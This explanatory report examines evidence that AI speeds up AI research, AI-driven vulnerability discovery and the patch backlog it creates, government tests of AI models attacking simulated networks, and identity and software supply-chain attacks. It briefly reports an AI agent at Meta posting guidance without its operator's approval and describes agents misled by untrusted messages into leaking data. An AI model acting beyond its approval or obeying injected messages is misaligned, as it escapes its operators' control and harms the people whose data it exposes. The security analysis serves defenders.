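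The measures can also disagree because they cover different work. Progress in mathematics would raise an index that includes mathematics benchmarks but might do little for results on METR's mostly software-based tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several metrics and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It found none on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but it had only about a year of earlier data there, which may be too little to reveal a change.

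### A closer look inside Anthropic

The best evidence of further acceleration since late 2025 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

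Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with the frontier, which can be faster than advancing it.

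METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. These views are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on experiments, data or staff without changing how fast its training runs grow. But they still conflict on how much AI contributed.

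Even METR's central estimates imply less than a doubling from AI alone. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is close to what Anthropic had said before the assessment, when it denied that AI had produced a sustained twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's effect as "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version put the central estimate just below two. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

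METR still concluded that the public August report understated the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models. An observer who tracks only released models may therefore notice a change in pace months late.

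Outsiders cannot check the assessment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

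### What the laboratories count as automation

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, but they choose the definitions and make the measurements themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

A share can rise this much even if people do as much work as before. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 80%. The extra lines might include valuable experiments, or tools that someone uses once and throws away.

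Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the feedback loop. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even accurate ratings would measure only who leads the work, and Claude could lead a quarter of it without making any of it better.

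Employees estimate much larger gains than the capability data suggest. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to estimate such effects accurately.

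OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate, so a system could meet it while failing at many of these tasks.

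OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and iXBT reports a later figure of 5.7. These figures measure effort, so running a second agent on the same problem doubles the count even if the answer is no better.

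### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that required code for running models.

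Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate AI's progress on real work. He estimates that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

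Part of the gap in task length comes from differences in how long people took to do the tasks. METR's testers lacked the background that OpenAI's researchers have, and Naam mentions estimates that this could make up to a tenfold difference. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- or fourfold. The growth rate is also hard to measure, because researchers may give better agents harder work, and the success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

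The required success rate also makes a large difference to measured growth. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. Four data points are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of tasks the data cover. Still, the calculation shows how Naam could be right that progress is slow at high reliability while agents quickly get better at long tasks.

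In research, an agent that succeeds half the time on long tasks is very useful if a test can quickly show which results to keep. If a researcher has to read everything to find the mistakes, much of the time saved is lost.

### More code and the same bottlenecks

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested longer, less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can do a project's engineering and still not produce acceptable research.

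OpenAI's staff described a similar division of labour, according to iXBT. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but one specialist in the initial training of models said an agent had suggested important ideas.

Outside AI laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may reach users later. But someone also has to decide what is worth building, review the code and persuade people to use the software, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

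Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate the speed of Anthropic's research from its code output, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The estimate depends on how far easily produced code can substitute for the rest of the work, so the speed of research can't be inferred from code output alone.

### Separating automation from faster progress

The code shares, the R&D Automation Index and OpenAI's success rates support the claim that AI does more of the work in AI laboratories than it did a year ago. The longer time horizons show that it can do more. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and the faster rise of the Epoch index since 2024 are evidence that progress itself has sped up.

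AI-driven research probably does not explain that earlier acceleration. Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025, after the acceleration had begun. New training methods and higher spending are more likely causes. The case that automation now speeds up progress therefore depends heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment covers only one company, and most of its best evidence is not public.

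Automation could still be useful even if the index keeps rising at a steady 14 to 15 points a year. New ideas may be getting harder to find, and without AI the index might rise more slowly.

The most useful evidence would be the pace of progress across the whole frontier, including unreleased models, while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power keep growing at their previous rates. The tests would have to include work that is hard to check automatically. If the pace rose for a year or more as automation increased, AI-driven research would be the most likely explanation. If Claude's share of leadership doubled from 26% to 52% and the pace stayed the same, automation would either be adding little or making up for harder problems.

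A company could distinguish between those two possibilities by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams several months before the others. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the model could compare what each team achieved with the same computing power. Dividing the difference by the new model's gain in index points would give the first direct measurement to compare with the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

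## Automated search for software flaws and the time needed to repair them

Finding a flaw in a program is only the first step towards removing it. Somebody then has to confirm the flaw, report it privately to the program's maintainers, and write, test and release a patch. After that, everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. An attacker who discovers the flaw independently can use it against any machine that does not yet have the patch, even after the patch is released.

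AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws far more than the later steps needed to repair them. The clearest evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have a similar model.

### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations,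 including some in power, water and healthcare.

These figures are claims by the company that makes the product and by partners with early access to it. Outsiders can't check most of them yet because, by convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to follow because the company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

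| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6-fold |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2-fold |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 | 6.5-fold |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0-fold |

Patches grew faster than reports, so the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws still tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

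That calculation is crude and probably too gloomy. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the reports are mistaken. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also lowered its count of reports in November after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

### Where flaws wait for people

The first delay comes from confirming that the candidate flaws are real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. The firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because they sit in code that attackers can't normally reach. Judging how severe a flaw is is harder than judging whether it exists. By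 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 62% of them.

Anthropic can skip the outside review and send candidates straight to maintainers who ask for them, and it had done so for more than 3,000 by November. This shortens the queue for outside review but lengthens the one maintainers face. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis from a company that tracks software flaws and their use in attacks, gives the results for 34 of them. By early November, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six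 as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Even if all nine turned out to be real, the project would have rejected about 56% of the 34, compared with the 6% that the outside firms rejected, although one project can't establish a general error rate.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched, so it understates the typical wait. Many of the 530 reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

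Companies repairing their own code move much faster. With Claude Opus 4.7, they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two UK government pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems. So AI can speed up repair when a paid team controls the code and can approve a change. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, who also have to decide whether a stranger's report is worth their time. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for more use of AI but don't directly give volunteers more time.

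A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic's 629 patches have been released, but users may not have installed them all. Installation is often where protection fails. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in its 2026 review that even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

VulnCheck is critical of the project as a whole. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 in the company's headline total. It also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those catalogued in 2026, and knew of attacks on only two of them.

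Two out of 442 is good news, but weak evidence that the findings are harmless, because defenders found these flaws first and reported them privately, which is supposed to prevent attacks. The figure also leaves out the thousands of reported flaws not yet in the public catalogue. VulnCheck's better point is that automated search can delay the repair of serious flaws if maintainers spend their time on minor or imaginary ones.

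### How far AI systems can carry an attack

An attacker usually has to combine many steps to take control of a company's network, because a single flaw is rarely enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how many of these steps AI can complete alone. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten attempts.

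That network was an easy target because the models started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

AISI has since built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route to control of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

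These results don't show that AI can break into well-defended companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But many real networks are less carefully built than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

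AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, much like METR's for software but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which implies about threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

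How far they exceeded them is unclear. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over time, so its results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. In a separate study of 291 tasks, Lyptus Research found that this kind of limit has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours with five times the budget. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, so the two groups agree that growth is rapid, although their levels are not comparable.

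### The defenders' head start

Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders some time, but probably not much. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers can't monitor them or withdraw them later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

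The open-source backlog tripled between the two sets of Glasswing totals, which are just over five months apart, about the length of this head start. If attackers get similar search tools before maintainers have caught up, early access will have produced a long list of known flaws and far fewer repairs.

The head start may already be shorter for some flaws. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* cites an Australian government warning that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. This suggests that a flaw becomes more dangerous once news of it starts to spread. It doesn't prove that the same models would have found the flaws unaided, because reproducing a discovery is easier when the researcher knows where to look.

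### Evidence from real attacks

On 11 May 2026, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to build a working exploit for a zero-day flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maintainers about the flaw, and they released a patch.

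This was the first confirmed case of its kind. It shows that criminals can get this far with AI, but not how often they do. As O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, Google shared little about the attackers or their target, so outsiders can't judge how much of the work AI did or whether skilled people could have done it as quickly.

According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, and none of the AI use it observed made a new class of attack possible. Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. Many needed no new flaw, because attackers can also enter through deceptive emails or stolen credentials.

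AI could still make the situation worse by letting attackers search more organisations for the same known weaknesses. In that case, installing existing patches might prevent more harm than finding thousands of new flaws. The NCSC's record also covers a year that ended before GPT-6 Astra was released, so it can't show how attackers will use models of that strength.

### Why measures of time to exploit disagree

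Published figures for time to exploit vary greatly, even though it seems the obvious way to judge whether defenders are fast enough. For example, the security company Mandiant and the public tracker Zero Day Clock define it differently and report very different values.

Suppose, for example, that attackers used five flaws. The first known attack came 30 days before the patch for one flaw, and 1, 4, 20 and 500 days after the patch for the other four.

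| Method | Time to exploit |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 99 days |
| Median of all five | 4 days |
| Mean without the zero-day and the 500-day case | 8 days |
| Mean without the 500-day case | −1 day |

All four answers are calculated correctly from the same attacks. The result also changes if the interval starts when the flaw is disclosed instead of when the patch comes out, or if it ends when working attack code appears instead of at the first known attack.

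Recent figures also omit attacks that have not happened yet. If the five patches had come out this spring, the 500-day attack would be missing and the mean would be −1 day. Compared with 99 days for an earlier year, that would look as if attackers had become much faster. A series grouped by year of disclosure can therefore fall steeply even when nothing has changed, and the most recent years will look worst.

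Patching can still help when the average is negative, because a zero-day attack may hit a few organisations before the patch is released while thousands of others still have time to install it. These averages also exclude flaws that nobody ever attacks. The useful figure for a hospital deciding how quickly to patch is the share of all similar flaws, including those never attacked, that attackers use within one day, one week or one month.

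### A backlog that grows or runs out

Faster search could help attackers by finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them. It could also help defenders by finding nearly all the flaws, leaving attackers few to use. A simple example with invented numbers can produce either result.

Suppose defenders find flaws at a rate of 100 a month, this rate doubles every four months, and they can repair 120 a month. The total found after t months is:

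flaws found = 577 × (2^(t/4) − 1)

The figure of 577 is 100 × 4 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, and comes from adding up a continuously rising rate. After a year, defenders have found about 4,040 flaws and repaired at most 1,440, leaving a backlog of about 2,600. The problem would not have been obvious at the beginning, because defenders could then repair flaws faster than they found them.

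If only 3,000 flaws exist, defenders find the last one after ten and a half months. The backlog of unrepaired flaws peaks near 1,750 and then shrinks by 120 a month until it clears in month 25. The table shows variations on this case.

| Assumption | Largest backlog | When the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the number of flaws | About 2,600 after a year, still growing | Never |
| 3,000 flaws | About 1,750 | Month 25 |
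| 3,000 flaws, and 240 repairs a month | About 880 | Month 14 |
| 3,000 flaws, and new code adds 50 a month | About 2,200 | Month 43 |
| 3,000 flaws, of which 150 are in devices that nobody can patch | About 1,750 | Month 24, except for the 150 |

The view that attackers gain is strongest during the first year, even when defenders eventually win. From about month six, a newly found flaw waits more than three months for repair if maintainers fix flaws in the order they were found, so it would still be unrepaired when the usual 90 days of secrecy ended. At the peak, with 3,000 flaws, the wait is more than 14 months. Maintainers can reduce the danger by repairing the worst flaws first, but that requires accurate severity ratings, and reviewers often disagree with the model's ratings.

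The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, because an attacker has to find a flaw before using it, and defenders may have a private list of hundreds of flaws that no attacker knows about. The backlog becomes dangerous when attackers can run the same search or when someone steals the list.

The hopeful view assumes a limited supply of findable flaws that a new model won't add to. Mozilla's experience casts doubt on this assumption. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier model had, although in a different version of the browser. A program in which one search finds no more flaws may therefore still contain many that a stronger model can find, and the "3,000" in the example could become 5,000 when the next model is released.

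Duplicates could provide better evidence of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Similarly, if independent searches keep finding the same flaws, fewer may remain. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, but this is not a proper test because the searches may not have been independent and a model may describe one flaw several times. Two different models searching the same program separately would give a more useful estimate.

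New code matters just as much. If there were 3,000 old flaws and 120 new ones appeared each month, repairs would never reduce the backlog once search had caught up. The number of new flaws may well rise, given the surge in AI-assisted coding that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. Developers could counter this by searching their code before releasing it, as some Glasswing partners already do. They could also use languages and designs that prevent whole types of flaw. The NCSC favours this approach in the long run because manual patching can't keep up with automated discovery.

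Patching cannot clear the whole backlog of software flaws, because some devices cannot be patched. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes older operational systems, such as those that run industrial equipment, which may be hard to patch or unable to support modern protections. Their owners can isolate or replace them, but a new industrial controller costs more than a software update. The software industry could therefore become safer overall while a water company with old equipment became more exposed to attack.

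The assumed doubling every four months is also doubtful. The number of candidates Anthropic found grew by about 900 a month between late May and early September, then by about 6,500 a month until November. This jump may reflect how much software Anthropic chose to search more than how quickly its models improved. Repair could also speed up. If repair capacity doubled every eight months from its initial 120, the backlog after a year would be about 1,500 instead of 2,600. If it doubled every four months, no backlog would form.

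Defenders could therefore plausibly win in software they actively maintain, especially if one team can search it for flaws, repair them and update the software. For volunteer projects and old equipment, the evidence so far suggests that attackers will have the advantage for at least the next few years.

### Patch deadlines and the risk of haste

Governments have mostly responded by asking organisations to patch faster. The NCSC now advises them to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take internet-connected systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. India expects organisations to patch within 12 hours. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead of users. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

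Installing patches faster also carries risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Testing is meant to prevent such failures, but an organisation that has to install five times as many patches has five times as many chances to install a faulty one.

Suppose an untested patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage that costs 500,000. The expected cost of skipping the test is 500. Now suppose the test takes ten days, and a server connected to the internet has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of suffering an attack that costs 5 million. The expected cost of waiting is 5,000, so the server's owner should install the patch immediately. For an isolated machine with a daily risk of one in a million, the expected cost of waiting is only 50, so its owner should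 test first. If AI made attacks ten times as likely, the isolated machine's expected cost of waiting would rise to 500, the same as that of skipping the test.

A single deadline for every machine would therefore be a mistake. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the NCSC tells organisations to start with systems exposed to the internet, to weigh the disruption that updates cause, and to use automatic updates that don't interrupt service where suppliers offer them. Suppliers can also send a patch to a small share of machines first and stop if those machines fail. A few hours of this would catch an update that crashes computers at once, but could miss a fault that appears only when a company runs its payroll at the end of the month.

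Deadlines for installing patches don't help when a flaw has no patch. Most of the backlog in Anthropic's figures consists of flaws that open-source maintainers have not yet patched. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts non-commercial open-source software, with good reason, since volunteers who faced legal penalties might stop maintaining it. Paying maintainers, or paying engineers to work alongside them, would address this part of the delay more directly than asking users to install patches faster.

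## Automated attacks on identity and software supply chains

Attackers often don't need a software flaw, because a stolen password gives them access to the same systems. Passwords are only one kind of credential. After someone logs in, the computer usually issues an access token, a string of characters that replaces the password on later requests. Programs can have their own accounts, called machine accounts, which a backup program might use to log in every night with no person present. Companies now also give AI agents credentials so that the agents can read email or change code on someone's behalf.

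Voices and faces can also serve as credentials. A bank may compare a caller's voice with a stored recording, and an employee who recognises the boss on the phone does the same informally. But a voice is not secret, and people cannot change theirs after a fraudster has copied it.

### What a login proves

A valid credential proves only that the sender has it. An attacker with an employee's token can open the same files as the employee, and the activity log will show the employee's name. Security teams therefore look for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new country, but genuine users also do unusual things.

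Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day, one of them by an attacker. If its detection software catches 99% of impostors and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and almost always one real one. An analyst who spent ten minutes on every alarm would need nearly 17 hours a day.

AI agents make unusual behaviour harder to define. A backup program does the same thing every night, so a change stands out. But an agent's work changes with its instructions, and opening hundreds of files at three in the morning may be part of a legitimate task.

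An agent can also cause harm without anyone stealing its credentials. In SiliconANGLE's security conference report *Adversaries log in* (2026), Ken Huang, who leads a project that scores AI vulnerabilities, warns about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. A stranger's message could mislead such an agent into sending that data out, and the agent would still pass every identity check.

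### Why cheap attempts matter

Impersonation pays when the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying:

expected profit per attempt = chance of success × gain from success − cost of attempt

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each success earns the attacker $5,000.

| Message | Cost of attempt | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | $20 | 1 in 1,000 | −$15 |
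| Tailored by AI, equally convincing | $0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | $4.90 |
| Tailored by AI, much less convincing | $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.40 |

AI can therefore make fraud profitable without being more persuasive than a person. It also exposes victims who were previously not worth the effort, such as small charities. Schneier on Security similarly argues that, for attacks in general, AI needs to excel at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful.

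The table leaves out some costs that AI may not reduce. A million similar messages give email providers many chances to spot the pattern, and thieves still need bank accounts to receive the money. If avoiding detection and getting accounts added $1 to the cost of each attempt, the less convincing AI messages would lose money.

### How well AI deceives people

In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails that AI had produced automatically. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts, but only 12% for generic emails. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over money, but the result supports the assumption in the table's second row. The experiment also used much weaker models than today's.

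In the best-known fraud case, from the same year, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The case proves that this kind of fraud can work, but one case is not enough to estimate how common it is.

Most claims about frequency come from companies that sell protection. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft documented a North Korean group using AI-generated personas to get IT jobs at global firms, and that Cloudflare has seen similar fraud. These are useful observations of real attackers, but they don't measure how often the attackers succeed. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% yearly rise in attacks by groups that use AI. That percentage depends on which attacks CrowdStrike notices and how it decides that AI was involved. It could also rise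 because attackers now use AI for routine work, without doing any more damage.

### Scarce attackers and human users

In *Scaling Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Nguyen argues that cybersecurity has rested on three unwritten assumptions and that all three are failing. The assumptions were that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive, that identity systems designed for people would also work for whatever came next, and that a person would remain involved in important decisions.

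There is good evidence that AI lets attackers use fewer resources. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets. A state already has skilled attackers, so this case mainly shows that AI saves labour. Schneier on Security describes a less well-resourced attacker who used Claude to steal credentials, choose which data to take and decide how much money to demand. Nguyen's other evidence is weaker. He considers a 38% rise in intrusions linked to China impractical without AI, but an intelligence service could also achieve that by hiring more people.

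The claim about identity is partly right. Machine accounts existed long before AI agents, so identity systems were never only for people. But a machine account usually does a fixed job, and its owner can limit it to the few permissions that job needs. An agent that might do anything an office worker does is much harder to restrict in advance. Nguyen also points out that a valid login cannot show whether the agent's actions match what its user intended.

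In Nguyen's example, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum in March 2026 without its operator's approval. A second employee followed the guidance and posted sensitive data, which stayed exposed for nearly two hours. Better identity checks might have stopped the agent from posting. But a person made the final mistake, so the case also shows the risk of relying too heavily on human judgement.

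Companies are removing some of that judgement anyway by automating reviews and approvals. Nguyen wants company boards to keep a written register of their security assumptions and review it every year. Doing so would be cheap and could reveal, for example, that a company automated its approval process two years ago without anyone deciding to. A yearly review would still be slow for a company that gives agents new permissions every week.

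### How one package reaches thousands of companies

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, and those packages depend on other packages. If a program uses ten packages and each of those uses ten more, the program depends on up to 110 packages, and its owner has never heard of many of the people who maintain them. Anyone who can publish a new version of one of these packages can run code on the owner's machines.

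An attacker who steals one maintainer's credentials can reach everyone who installs the next release, which many users do automatically. A company can avoid automatic updates by pinning a package, which keeps its software on a chosen version until someone changes it.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects software to AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The versions collected passwords, tokens and other credentials from the machines that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

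Other accounts give a shorter exposure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Both download counts imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so the accounts disagree mainly about how long the versions were available. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because PyPI runs the registry.

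Neither count measures the number of victims. One company may download a package hundreds of times a day, each time on a temporary machine with few secrets. The harm can also spread through other packages. Willison's source found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version pin that would have blocked the malicious versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, claims more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines, but download data cannot confirm those figures.

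One confirmed victim is Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI companies. The Record reports that the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. After an investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) said the attack had exposed sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both parties have an interest in how large the breach appears, since Lapsus$ benefits from exaggerating it and Mercor from minimizing it.

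### Did AI cause the LiteLLM attack?

Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM attributes any part of the attack to AI. Both trace it to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. AI may have played a part in that compromise, but nobody has confirmed it.

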